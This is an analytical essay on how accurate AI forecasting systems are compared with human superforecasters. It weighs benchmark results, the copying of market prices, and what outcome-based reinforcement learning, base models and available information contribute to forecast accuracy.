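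AI systems did even better on dataset questions, which ForecastBench generates from public data series. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that counts only these questions. The institute expects such early rankings to hold up. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, is more doubtful. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by mid-April as more questions resolved.

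### Was it a fair test of the humans?

After the July announcement, Good Judgment objected that the AI systems had kept improving while the human forecasts had not been updated. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute agrees with much of the objection. The institute warns that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time and says the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It planned to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026, which would replace the old forecasts.

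In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment also complains about the working conditions in 2024. The superforecasters had many questions and little time, worked largely alone, and did little updating of their forecasts. They eventually saw one another's forecasts, but they lacked the teams that Good Judgment regards as essential to how superforecasters work. About eight people forecast each question, while even the company's basic client projects use at least 16.

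Doubling the number of forecasters wouldn't help much on its own. If their independent errors have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, averaging 16 forecasts instead of eight improves the expected Brier score by about 0.0014. Discussion and regular updates could help more. The FutureEval Pros could discuss their forecasts, but their lead over the bots in 2026 was still too small to distinguish from zero. When Good Judgment wrote in July that the Pros had led every Metaculus comparison by a large margin, it was describing the earlier seasons.

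The company also objects to the questions. ForecastBench's dataset questions come from sources that AI developers know in advance and can prepare for. Some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's clients ask more often about new situations with little data, and usually want a range of outcomes instead of a yes or no. Success on ForecastBench may not carry over to such questions. But that limits the result's meaning for both sides, and it gives no reason to think the superforecasters would have won by more on the questions they were asked.

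### Repeating the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench's prompt includes the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. A system can therefore score well just by repeating the price. Good Judgment cites the benchmark team's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. On 26 of 122 questions, it gave exactly the market price.

A skilled forecaster will agree with a good market most of the time, so a high correlation doesn't prove copying. About half of the benchmark's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for disagreement. Exact matches with the market price on a fifth of the questions are harder to explain without copying.

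Dominus calculates how many points the price is worth on the benchmark's index for market questions, as of August 2026:

| Forecaster | Index (higher is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeats the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

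The test models did little better than a constant 50% forecast when they weren't given the market price, and when they were given it, they would have scored higher by repeating it unchanged. Three quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better than repeating the price. A respectable score on market questions is therefore poor evidence of judgement.

Access to market prices is less of a problem for the comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters, who saw prices too. Some of the superforecasters wrote that they had relied on them. Both Cassi and the superforecasters scored about five points more than a forecaster who repeated the price would have.

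Those five points could be luck. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market, and with that many tests, some entries will appear to beat it by chance. He therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

The finding that "none was better" is weaker than it sounds, because the test could not have identified a single outstanding forecaster, however good it was. If only one entry had a real edge, it would have needed a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass. Dominus estimated the p-values by resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times, which cannot produce a value below 0.0005. For any entry to pass, at least six would have had to reach that minimum.

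The market price in this test is also harder to beat than the one in the prompt, because it dates from the day the forecast is due and so reflects ten more days of news. On questions where both prices are known, the newer one has a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entry that repeated the price it was given would score worse than the newer price, so some of the 442 may just be copying.

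Without the correction, Cassi's p-value is 0.004 and the superforecasters' is 0.017. Dominus considers it fair to use the uncorrected values for these two because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi in July for its high score, largely on the same questions that Dominus used in August. If the top entry on a long list got there partly by luck, testing it again on the same data counts that luck as skill. Cassi's results on questions that resolve after August would be a cleaner test.

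Good Judgment also points to a test in which the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based forecasts. By Good Judgment's account, the superforecasters beat both. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, compared with the low 90s for the market.

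There were only about 14 such decisions, though, and raising a forecast from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by just 0.006. The test shows that one AI system relied on the market. It doesn't support Good Judgment's further claim that an AI that uses market prices can't resist an overreaction. A model trained on outcomes could learn when prices tend to overreact, if its training questions included enough examples.

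Copying matters less in FutureEval because the Pros' forecasts stay hidden. Bots that search the web may still find market prices for the same events, but the Pros may find them too.

### Winning the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open competition in which people and AI systems forecast the same events over about four months. The Hindustan Times reported that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Cup that ended in September 2026. No AI had won before. In the spring Cup, an AI system from the startup Preseen had come third, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

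This is good evidence that AI systems can compete with strong human forecasters, but the Cup isn't designed to measure which group is better. The human entrants choose to compete for a share of $5,000, and the best forecasters in the world may not take part. The number of entrants on each side also affects which side is likely to win. If 30 bots and 10 people were all equally skilled, a bot would win three times in four. FutureEval avoids this by choosing both teams before it looks at their results on the shared questions.

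The Cup also gives the most points to forecasters who are close to the right answer for the longest time. A bot can check the news on every question each day, while a person with a job will miss some of it. That helps anyone who needs forecasts, but it's different from weighing the same evidence better. In Telling the Future, a forecaster who works with Preseen compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. He thinks AI systems are now close to skilled humans, mostly because of how much research they can do. He writes that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board.

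Trading profits are even weaker evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and traders whose bots lose money don't make the news. A forecaster can also make money while being less accurate than the market overall, as Turtel and colleagues' model did in simulated trading.

### What the leading systems are made of

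The makers of the top systems disclose very different amounts:

| System | Result in 2026 | What its maker has disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cassi | Best AI system on ForecastBench in July | Several language models with a search pipeline |
| xAI and Google DeepMind entries | Close behind Cassi | No method given in the July announcement |
| Lightning Rod's Foresight-v3 | Fourth on ForecastBench in early July | Small model that runs on one GPU |
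| Torchcast | Top three places on the preliminary board | Own trained models combined with commercial ones |
| Jeffrey Liang's bot | Won the September Metaculus Cup | Under 150 hours of work and a couple of thousand dollars |
| GreeneiBot2 | Best bot in FutureEval's spring tournament | Parallel searches and repeated forecasts with commercial models |

Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news on each and discards articles that are old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another reads their reasoning before giving the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes Cassi's recent progress to better handling of information and data sources, and doesn't mention training a model.

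Liang's budget, which covered both computing and data, makes a large training run unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. His bot beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

Better general models explain part of the progress. Metaculus runs dozens of simple bots that share one prompt and differ mainly in the model they use. In spring 2026, it tested eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.56 to 11.32 without a new prompt or additional training.

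Scaffolds seem to explain another part. The best of Metaculus's simple bots placed second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th out of 134 that autumn, and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. After surveying 39 bot makers about the autumn tournament, Metaculus concluded that scaffolds matter much more once everyone uses a leading model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, general models trail the specialised systems built on them by about six months.

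Scaffolds probably contributed less than the simple bots' fall in the rankings suggests. Metaculus left its own bots unchanged throughout the spring season, while other developers could switch to newer models. Of the ten best-placed outside developers who answered a survey, nine used GPT-5.4, while Metaculus's best simple bot used GPT-5.1. The developers had both better models and better scaffolds, and their separate effects can't be determined from the ranking. In the survey, using GPT-5.4 was the feature most closely associated with a high score, although none of the 33 features was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

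Choosing a different search service made little difference. Metaculus tried eleven research setups with the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and none was clearly best. Access to unusual information may help more. Mantic, for example, gives its system paywalled data, and Preseen is trying to score pundits on their past predictions to decide which ones to use.

Developers can also learn from outcomes without training a model. They backtest a bot on resolved questions, change its instructions and try again. They use the same feedback as outcome training, but to improve the scaffold while the model stays the same. Bots developed this way may have benefited a great deal from resolved questions even where nobody used reinforcement learning.

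### What can be credited to outcome training?

Foresight-v3, a model that runs on a single GPU, is the best candidate for a near-human result from outcome training. Lightning Rod (2026) reports that it had an overall index of 67.7 on ForecastBench in early July, when the superforecaster median was first with 69.3. The difference is about 0.01 in Brier score, less than half the gap between superforecasters and the public in the 2024 study.

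Lightning Rod doesn't say in its announcement how it trained the version of Foresight-v3 on the leaderboard, though it does say that customers can have the model trained for particular subjects. An earlier model in the series, Foresight-32B, came from the outcome training in *Future-as-Label*, so Foresight-v3 was probably trained in a similar way. The ranking also comes from Lightning Rod, and it can change daily as questions resolve.

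Even if outcome training produced Foresight-v3, its score wouldn't show how much the training added. ForecastBench's tournament lets entrants use search and other tools, combine several forecasts and see market prices. The test models in Dominus's comparison gained more than 16 index points on market questions just from seeing the price. To measure what training added, Lightning Rod would have to enter the same base model without the training, with the same tools and prices.

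Torchcast's results are even harder to interpret. Its system combines its trained models with commercial ones, and Torchcast hasn't disclosed what it trained its models to do, which could be copying good forecasts or choosing useful articles. Its top places are also on the preliminary board, which leaves out market questions.

The xAI and Google DeepMind entries may or may not involve outcome training. The same is true of any scaffold built on a commercial model, since the model's developer could have included forecasting questions in its reinforcement learning without announcing it. Cassi's success therefore shows that a company can reach this level without reporting any outcome training of its own, but not that a system can reach it without outcome training.

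The controlled experiments by Turtel and colleagues, Ye and colleagues and others are therefore still the best evidence that outcome training improves forecasts. The live results show that AI systems, by whatever means, can be about as accurate as Pros on short-term questions. These results don't show what happens when developers apply outcome training to the strongest models, where a human ceiling would matter most.

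Metaculus could test the effect of outcome training on FutureEval by running a base model and its outcome-trained version as two of its simple bots, with the same prompt and the same news. Mantic's training gain of about 7 points on the Metaculus baseline score would be worth about 5 points on FutureEval's scale. The margin of error for one of these bots over a spring season was about 4 points, so an effect that large could be detectable within a season or two.

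## Does the underlying model limit what training can add?

The base model probably limits what short training runs can add, because outcome training can only reinforce what appears in the model's own rollouts. Part of the measured improvement is better calibration, which developers can get without reinforcement learning. Some of the rest looks like better discrimination, though few papers report enough detail to check this. The limit has no particular connection to human skill, and it changes when developers start from a stronger model.

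### What the model can tell apart

A language model turns the text it reads into lists of numbers, called activations, and calculates its next word from them. If two situations produce the same activations, the model will give the same forecast for both, and training can't raise one forecast without raising the other. Suppose half of all ceasefires have outside monitors and hold 80% of the time, while the other half have none and hold 40% of the time. If a model's activations don't distinguish the two groups, its best forecast is 60% for every ceasefire. Its Brier score would then be 0.04 worse per question, on average, than that of a forecaster who gives 80% for monitored ceasefires and 40% for the rest.

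If the activations do differ, training can use that difference, even if the model currently forecasts about 60% in both cases. Training on outcomes raises the forecast more often when there are monitors, and the updates can link that increase to the activations present in those cases. Training also changes the activations, so a faint distinction can become clearer. "Representation quality" refers to how well the activations separate situations that call for different forecasts.

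A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations without altering the model. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to an open-ended forecasting question would prove right. They compared the probes with the confidence the models stated. The figures below give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

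| Model | Stated confidence | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, general model | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, general model | 0.691 | 0.783 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, trained to forecast with reinforcement learning | 0.758 | 0.756 |

In the general models, the activations seem to contain information that the stated confidence leaves out. Some rollouts revealed the answer or the probability partway through the reasoning, which could have helped the probe. Without those rollouts, the probe's lead is clear only for GLM-4.5-Air, the model that Ye and colleagues trained on outcomes.

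In the model already trained to forecast, the probe was no better than the model's stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training may have taught the model to state what its activations already contained. But the three models differ in more than their training, so probing one model before and after training would be much better evidence. The probes also predict whether the model's own answer is right, not whether a yes-or-no event will happen.

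Missing knowledge is harder to fix. Sarfati and colleagues had a larger Eternis model answer without reasoning first. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the same answer it usually gave after reasoning, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the model's candidates, so training would have nothing to reinforce.

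### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a checker can mark each answer right or wrong.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled many answers to each problem from models before and after training, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of k answers was right (pass@k). The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with dozens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems on the Minerva mathematics benchmark than its trained version. In another run, training raised the success rate of single attempts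 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can do. A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions went beyond its base model's limits. They leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning would do the same.

Liu and colleagues' *ProRL* (2025) offers evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. According to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues' *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues report that the model found solution strategies its base model could not, and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks.

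Work from 2026 supports parts of both positions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But accuracy rose from 30% to 41% when the researchers restarted a run that had apparently levelled off and continued it for 2,000 steps.

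Aggregate scores can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that the trained model could solve some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. But there were more problems that the base model had solved and the trained model no longer could, so the overall pass@256 fell.

One explanation, proposed in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), is that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at simple steps, which then combine into solutions that were absent before. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so the complete solution is practically beyond its ability even though it can do every step. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will solve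 the problem about 60% of the time.

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied a small model that learns to find paths through a network. If a correct path earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, each reinforcement learning update is equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own correct paths. The model can move beyond its starting point because the new correct paths it finds become training data for the next round. But its answers also become less varied, and they keep narrowing even after it solves every training problem.

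Training still needs useful strategies to select from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), one model first learnt to solve arithmetic puzzles by reasoning forwards, another by reasoning backwards, and a third learnt both strategies. Reinforcement learning extended the first two models' skill to longer puzzles, but their accuracy levelled off at about 60% and 50%. The third model did better because it could learn which strategy to use. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds that training is riskiest on problems the base model solves only occasionally, because the model may lose those rare solutions.

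Forecasting runs have been comparatively short. One of the longer ones described below lasted 200 steps, compared with about 2,000 for *ProRL* and over 7,000 for the longest runs by Khatri and colleagues. Forecasting models have therefore probably gained more in reliability than in new ability. Greater reliability is still valuable, because a user needs one good forecast and can't tell which of 256 is best until the outcome is known.

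### Why pass@k doesn't work for forecasts

On yes-or-no questions, a model with no knowledge at all can get a near-perfect pass@k score. If it forecasts 0% in one rollout out of 20 and 100% in another, the chance that at least one of 128 rollouts gives a perfect forecast is 99.9%. A trained model that keeps its forecasts between 10% and 90% will never give a perfect one, so it will score worse on this test even if its forecasts are much better.

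Lucky guesses are a problem in mathematics too, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand. For 24 of the 25 hardest problems that a base model solved on one benchmark, they found at least one correct chain of reasoning. The same check doesn't work for forecasts, because the quality of the reasoning doesn't determine whether a forecast turns out to be right.

Pass@k makes more sense for open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rarer. Even there, it rewards a model for listing many candidates, whether or not the model can identify the most likely one.

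### A fairer test

A better comparison gives the base model every cheap improvement before measuring what training added:

1. Sample the base model many times on each question and average its forecasts. This removes much of the random variation between rollouts.
2. Use a separate set of resolved questions to fit a simple curve from the averaged forecasts to the actual frequencies. If events given 80% happen 65% of the time, the curve turns 80% into 65%.
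3. Do the same for the trained model, and compare the two on new questions.

The order matters because averaging can make forecasts too cautious. If several rollouts each use different evidence for the same event, the combined evidence may justify a higher probability than any of them gave. Applying the curve after averaging can correct for this.

Neither step teaches the base model anything new about the events. If the trained model's lead disappears, training had only reduced noise and improved calibration. If the lead remains, the trained model has better discrimination but not necessarily new knowledge, because training may have taught it to use information that was already in the base model's activations. A probe on the base model could help to check for that information.

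### How much of the lead survives?

The most informative numbers come from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions under five proper scoring rules and tested each version on 965 others. Training with the Brier score improved the model's Brier score on the test questions from 0.186 to 0.165. Always forecasting 28.5%, the share of test questions that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.204.

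The main comparison didn't include a recalibrated base model, but the calibration gap gives a lower bound on how much recalibration would improve the Brier score. The gap is the average difference between stated probability and actual frequency across ten bins. Shifting all the forecasts in a bin by that bin's difference improves the bin's Brier score by the difference squared. The average of the squares can't be smaller than the square of the average, so a calibration gap of 0.110 means an improvement of at least 0.110², or 0.012.

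The same calculation works for the 14-billion-parameter model in Turtel and colleagues' 2025 experiment:

| Model | Brier score | Calibration gap | Recalibrated Brier score, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.174 |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.162 |
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 | 0.207 |
| 14B model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.186 |

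If each model's differences are about equally large in every bin, recalibrating both versions of each model reduces the trained version's lead from 0.021 to 0.012 for gpt-oss-120b and from 0.025 to 0.021 for the 14B model. Calibration would then account for about two fifths of gpt-oss-120b's improvement and a sixth of the 14B model's. The true shares could be higher or lower if the differences are uneven. The calculation also slightly overstates the benefit of recalibration because it uses the answers to the test questions.

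By a separate measure, gpt-oss-120b also seems to have become better at distinguishing events that happen from those that don't. When one event happened and another didn't, it gave the higher forecast to the one that happened 75.1% of the time, up from 72.5%. Recalibration that keeps the forecasts in the same order can't produce this gain. But each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so luck may explain some of the difference.

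Averaging could still explain part of the improvement, because these figures describe single forecasts. To check this, the 2026 paper uses a statistical model that divides an improvement into less bias, less noise and more information about the outcome. Turtel and colleagues estimate that training with the Brier score mainly added information and hardly reduced noise, while training with the logarithmic score reduced noise much more. The Brier-trained model's advantage in information remained when they took the median of five forecasts. This is the best evidence so far that outcome training does more than recalibrate a model and reduce its noise, although it depends on the statistical model's assumptions and covers only one base model.

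Averaging could explain more of the gain over the base model in the 2025 experiment, because the best result there combines seven forecasts and the base model's score doesn't. But combining forecasts doesn't always help, and it gave mixed results for the untrained model in *Future-as-Label*. Turtel and colleagues have published their test questions, headlines and outcomes, and the base model's weights are open, so anyone could run the full test.

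Other experiments report less about whether training improved discrimination or only calibration. The model's top answer was right more often after training in Ye and colleagues' experiment. Simple recalibration wouldn't change which answer comes first, so this is probably better discrimination, although averaging might have achieved some of it. Accuracy also improved in *FutureWorld*, but on yes-or-no questions recalibration alone can raise accuracy by moving forecasts from the wrong side of 50% to the right side. Thinking Machines' post about Mantic gives an overall score that doesn't separate calibration from discrimination.

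### Fitting a limit to the learning curve

Another way to look for a limit is to measure how quickly improvement slows down. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study this, mostly in mathematics. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model gets right, R, after an amount of computing C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the upper limit. C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its limit is 60%, C_mid is 1,000 hours and B is 1. It reaches 40% after 1,000 hours, 50% after 3,000 and 56% after 9,000. If C_mid were halved, the model would reach each score in half the hours, but its limit would still be 60%.

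The curves predicted longer runs well. From the first 50,000 hours of their largest run, Khatri and colleagues closely forecast its performance at 100,000.

A larger model, larger batches and more room for reasoning all raised the fitted limit. Changing the loss function also raised it, and more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Other choices mostly affected speed, including how the method averages the loss over words and answers, and whether the system generates new answers while still training on earlier ones.

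Khatri and colleagues also found that dividing rewards by their standard deviation made little difference. That finding doesn't apply to forecasting, where the division can push a model's probabilities to 0% or 100%. When rewards are reliable, the choice affects only how fast a model learns, but in forecasting it can change what the model learns.

A fitted limit also doesn't prove that a limit exists. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to the same training runs, an S-shaped one with an upper limit and one that rose steadily and without limit with the logarithm of the computing power used. Both fitted the observed part of training well. The run that gained 11 percentage points after apparently levelling off is another reason for caution.

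No forecasting study appears to have fitted such a curve. Mantic comes closest, reporting that its model eventually stopped improving, but one run with one base model isn't enough to identify the cause.

A forecasting curve would also be harder to interpret. Khatri and colleagues scaled up computing by training on the same problems repeatedly, but a forecasting model that sees a question again may remember the outcome. More training therefore needs more questions, and a plateau could mean that the model has stopped learning from new ones. The fitted limit would also include the irreducible uncertainty of the events. Researchers could test whether the base model is responsible by fitting curves for several base models with the same questions and news. If stronger models level off at better scores, the base model was limiting the weaker ones. If all the models level off at the same score, the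 cause is more likely to be the questions, the news or the events.

### Stronger models forecast better without special training

Most of the leading forecasting systems run on general models, so they improve whenever those models do. In Thinking Machines' post, Mantic attributes the rise of AI systems in the Metaculus Cup to more capable off-the-shelf models and says better scaffolds have sped it up.

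In Mantic's later experiment, gpt-oss-120b scored below every leading general model in the comparison before training and caught up with the best of them afterwards. One training run therefore improved its score by roughly as much as switching from a good open-weight model to the best commercial one would. An advantage of that size may not last long if general models trail specialised systems by only about six months, as Astral Codex Ten estimates.

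Training can sometimes make up for a model's smaller size, as it did in *Future-as-Label*. Xu et al. think the similar result for the 14B model suggests, but doesn't establish, that a well-designed reward can partly offset a difference in size.

But developers can also train the larger model. In mathematics, Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning to overtake a smaller one, and that its fitted limit was much higher. If forecasting works the same way, developers would do better to train a strong model than a weak one.

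A team that wants accurate forecasts now can probably get them most cheaply by starting with the strongest model it can get, averaging several forecasts, and then recalibrating them on resolved questions. A simple calibration curve has only two or three parameters, so a few hundred questions may be enough to fit it. Outcome training makes more sense after these steps, or when the team needs a small model to keep running costs low or a model whose mistakes differ from those of the commercial models.

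It is still unclear how much outcome training would add to the strongest models. If its main benefit is calibration, a model that is already well calibrated has little to gain. If it teaches a model to weigh evidence better, a stronger model might gain as much as a weak one, or more, because its activations distinguish more situations. Mantic plans to train larger models, including Kimi K2.5, the only model it could train that had a higher starting score than gpt-oss-120b. Training both on the same questions, then comparing their recalibrated and averaged forecasts from before and after training, would show whether the gain shrinks as the base model improves.

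## Does the information the model can see limit its accuracy?

The information a model sees limits its accuracy, because even a perfectly trained model can only make the best forecast its evidence supports. In some experiments, better information improved forecasts more than training did. This limit can be mistaken for a ceiling at human performance if the people in the comparison have read more than the model. Letting a model search for itself during training should raise the limit, but no experiment has yet shown by how much.

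### What training can't fix

Suppose a model reads in a news summary that a union has voted to strike, and 40% of such votes lead to a strike. A fuller report would also include whether pay talks are continuing. In half of the cases they are, and 10% of these end in a strike. In the other half the talks have collapsed, and 70% end in a strike. A forecaster who knows whether talks are continuing can achieve an expected Brier score of 0.15. With only the summary, the best forecast is always 40%, which scores 0.24. A model that starts out forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so training on summaries can improve its score by at most 0.01.

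Ye and colleagues call the 0.09 difference between 0.15 and 0.24 the information gap and the remaining 0.01 the reporting gap. They prove that the two add up to the model's total shortfall under any strictly proper score, provided no information leaks from the future. Under the Brier score, extra information improves the expected score by the average squared change it makes to the best forecast. In the strike example, the best forecast moves by 30 percentage points each time, and 0.3² is 0.09. A fact that moves it by 5 points improves the score by only 0.0025, so a forecaster can read a lot of new information without becoming much more accurate.

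Ye and colleagues tested different models with the same articles and with no articles. Their trained model scored 0.765 from the question alone and 0.628 with the articles it had collected (on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better), an improvement of 0.137. By comparison, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 when both read the same articles. It was already ahead by 0.035 without articles, so over half of that advantage came from better default probabilities.

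### Levy's plateau

The main experiment in Levy's thesis appears to show an information limit directly. He trained Qwen models of three sizes on the prices of 512 Polymarket questions. Each prompt included a short news summary written by a search model from the company Perplexity, and could be no longer than 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words. Levy scored each forecast p against the market price m with

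m log p + (1 − m) log(1 − p).

Higher scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores −0.69. The results average two runs for each size of Qwen model:

| Model | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not trained by Levy | −0.62 | |

All three model sizes levelled off in about the same range, and Levy concluded that the summaries were limiting their accuracy. He also found that the trained models consistently treated false summaries as true. One summary wrongly implied that a market on whether Israel and Iran would break their ceasefire had resolved "yes", and the model forecast 100% when the market price was 0.6%.

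Noise could also have hidden a difference between model sizes. The best and worst of the six runs both came from the 7B model, so two runs per size can't rule out a real advantage of 0.1 for the larger model. All the models were also trained on only 512 questions, once each, and might have improved further with more.

The scoring method could also cause the models to plateau at similar scores. A model that copied every market price would still score below zero, because it can score zero only when the price is 0% or 100%. If every price were 10%, a perfect copy would score −0.33, which is within the range where the models stopped. To find out how much the models could still improve, Levy would have to subtract a perfect copy's score from theirs.

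False summaries could also account for much of the plateau. Levy capped the penalty at −5 per question and used the last 128 questions for validation, so eight confident mistakes like the ceasefire forecast would lower the average on those questions by 0.31. The model would still be limited by its information, but it would need more reliable summaries rather than longer ones.

Levy also tried combining two longer summaries and allowed prompts of up to 4,096 tokens. The trained Qwen models improved somewhat, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved much more. He suggests that the larger model was better able to use the extra information. This fits the idea that accuracy is limited mainly by information when information is scarce, and mainly by the model when it isn't. But the summaries differed in more than length. Levy told the summarizing models not to include a forecast in the longer summaries and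 gave no such instruction for the short ones, so some short summaries may have contained an opinion that a small model could copy.

In his October 2026 note, Levy responds to readers who thought the ceasefire example showed leakage. He had collected the summary and the price at the same time, so the traders could have known everything in the summary. He also checked all 1,024 summaries for market prices and found eight with the current price or a figure close to it, including four of the short ones. He calculates that those four could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, averaged over all 512 questions. If all four were among the 128 validation questions, the maximum would be 0.16, still less than the trained models' lead of 0.2 to 0.3 over Claude. But Claude had barely beaten a constant 50%, so this lead is weak evidence of how close the models came to skilled human forecasters.

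In *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, Levy makes the stronger claim that performance improved with better base models and more training until it reached a plateau, and that the height of the plateau depended on the size of the summary. A good test would be to train one model on the same questions with summaries of several lengths, ideally scoring every version against real outcomes.

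### Training with and without research

The comparison in Mantic's Thinking Machines post is cleaner because it uses one base model and real outcomes. In the main run, gpt-oss-120b received Mantic's research summaries and tools for building a probability distribution, and training raised its score by 7 points, from 38.6 to 45.8. In a second run without the research or the tools, the model gained only 3 points and never reached 38.6. The untrained model with the research and tools was more accurate than the trained one without them.

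Since the second model gained 3 points and still finished below 38.6, the research and tools must have added more than 3 points before training and more than 7 by the end. The gap probably grew because a model can learn to weigh evidence only if it has some. Without news, it can learn how often ministers resign, but not how to tell a minister in real trouble from one with a few bad headlines. The tools may also account for part of the difference. A third run with the research but not the tools would separate the two effects.

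Search also helps models that have had no special training in forecasting. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight recent models on 287 questions, with and without search limited to information published before 1 July 2026. Search improved every model's Brier score. The average gain was 3.4 points on an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100, or roughly 0.03 in Brier score at these models' level of accuracy.

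Models that read more pages per question tended to improve more, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the eight models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it opened less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the most and gained the most. Eight models is a small sample, and the models that read more may also be better at using what they read. Varying how much the same model reads would be a stronger test.

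### How a model learns to search the past

Mantic and Levy's thesis both collected the news before training began. The model then learnt to use that news but not to find better news. To train both skills on questions that have already resolved, researchers need a search tool that works as it would have worked on the forecast date:

1. The researchers choose a date before the answer was known. *Do Your Own Research* uses dates between 7 and 90 days before resolution.
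2. The model writes a search query, and the software returns only material from before that date.
3. The model can then open a page, search again or request data. For a Wikipedia article, the software returns the last revision before the forecast date. For other pages, Levy's newer system uses the Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages as they looked in the past. Share prices and Google search trends are easier, because the software can simply cut off the series at the right date.
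4. The model submits a probability. GRPO then reinforces the better-scoring rollouts, including the search queries in them.

Because each rollout does its own research, one may find an important article that the others miss, and training can reward it for that. But the reward also depends on chance, since a rollout that finds the right article and sensibly forecasts 80% will still get a poor score one time in five.

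*Do Your Own Research* trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B this way on a little over 2,000 questions. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, with missing answers counted as forecasts of 50%. The difference is far too small to mean anything, although the paper presents it as beating every leading model it tested. Both models did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. The market price, which the models couldn't see, scored 0.189. When the paper let the models see the price, their scores improved to between 0.186 and 0.215. Hiding the price worsened the leading commercial models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times as much as any gain the paper measured from training.

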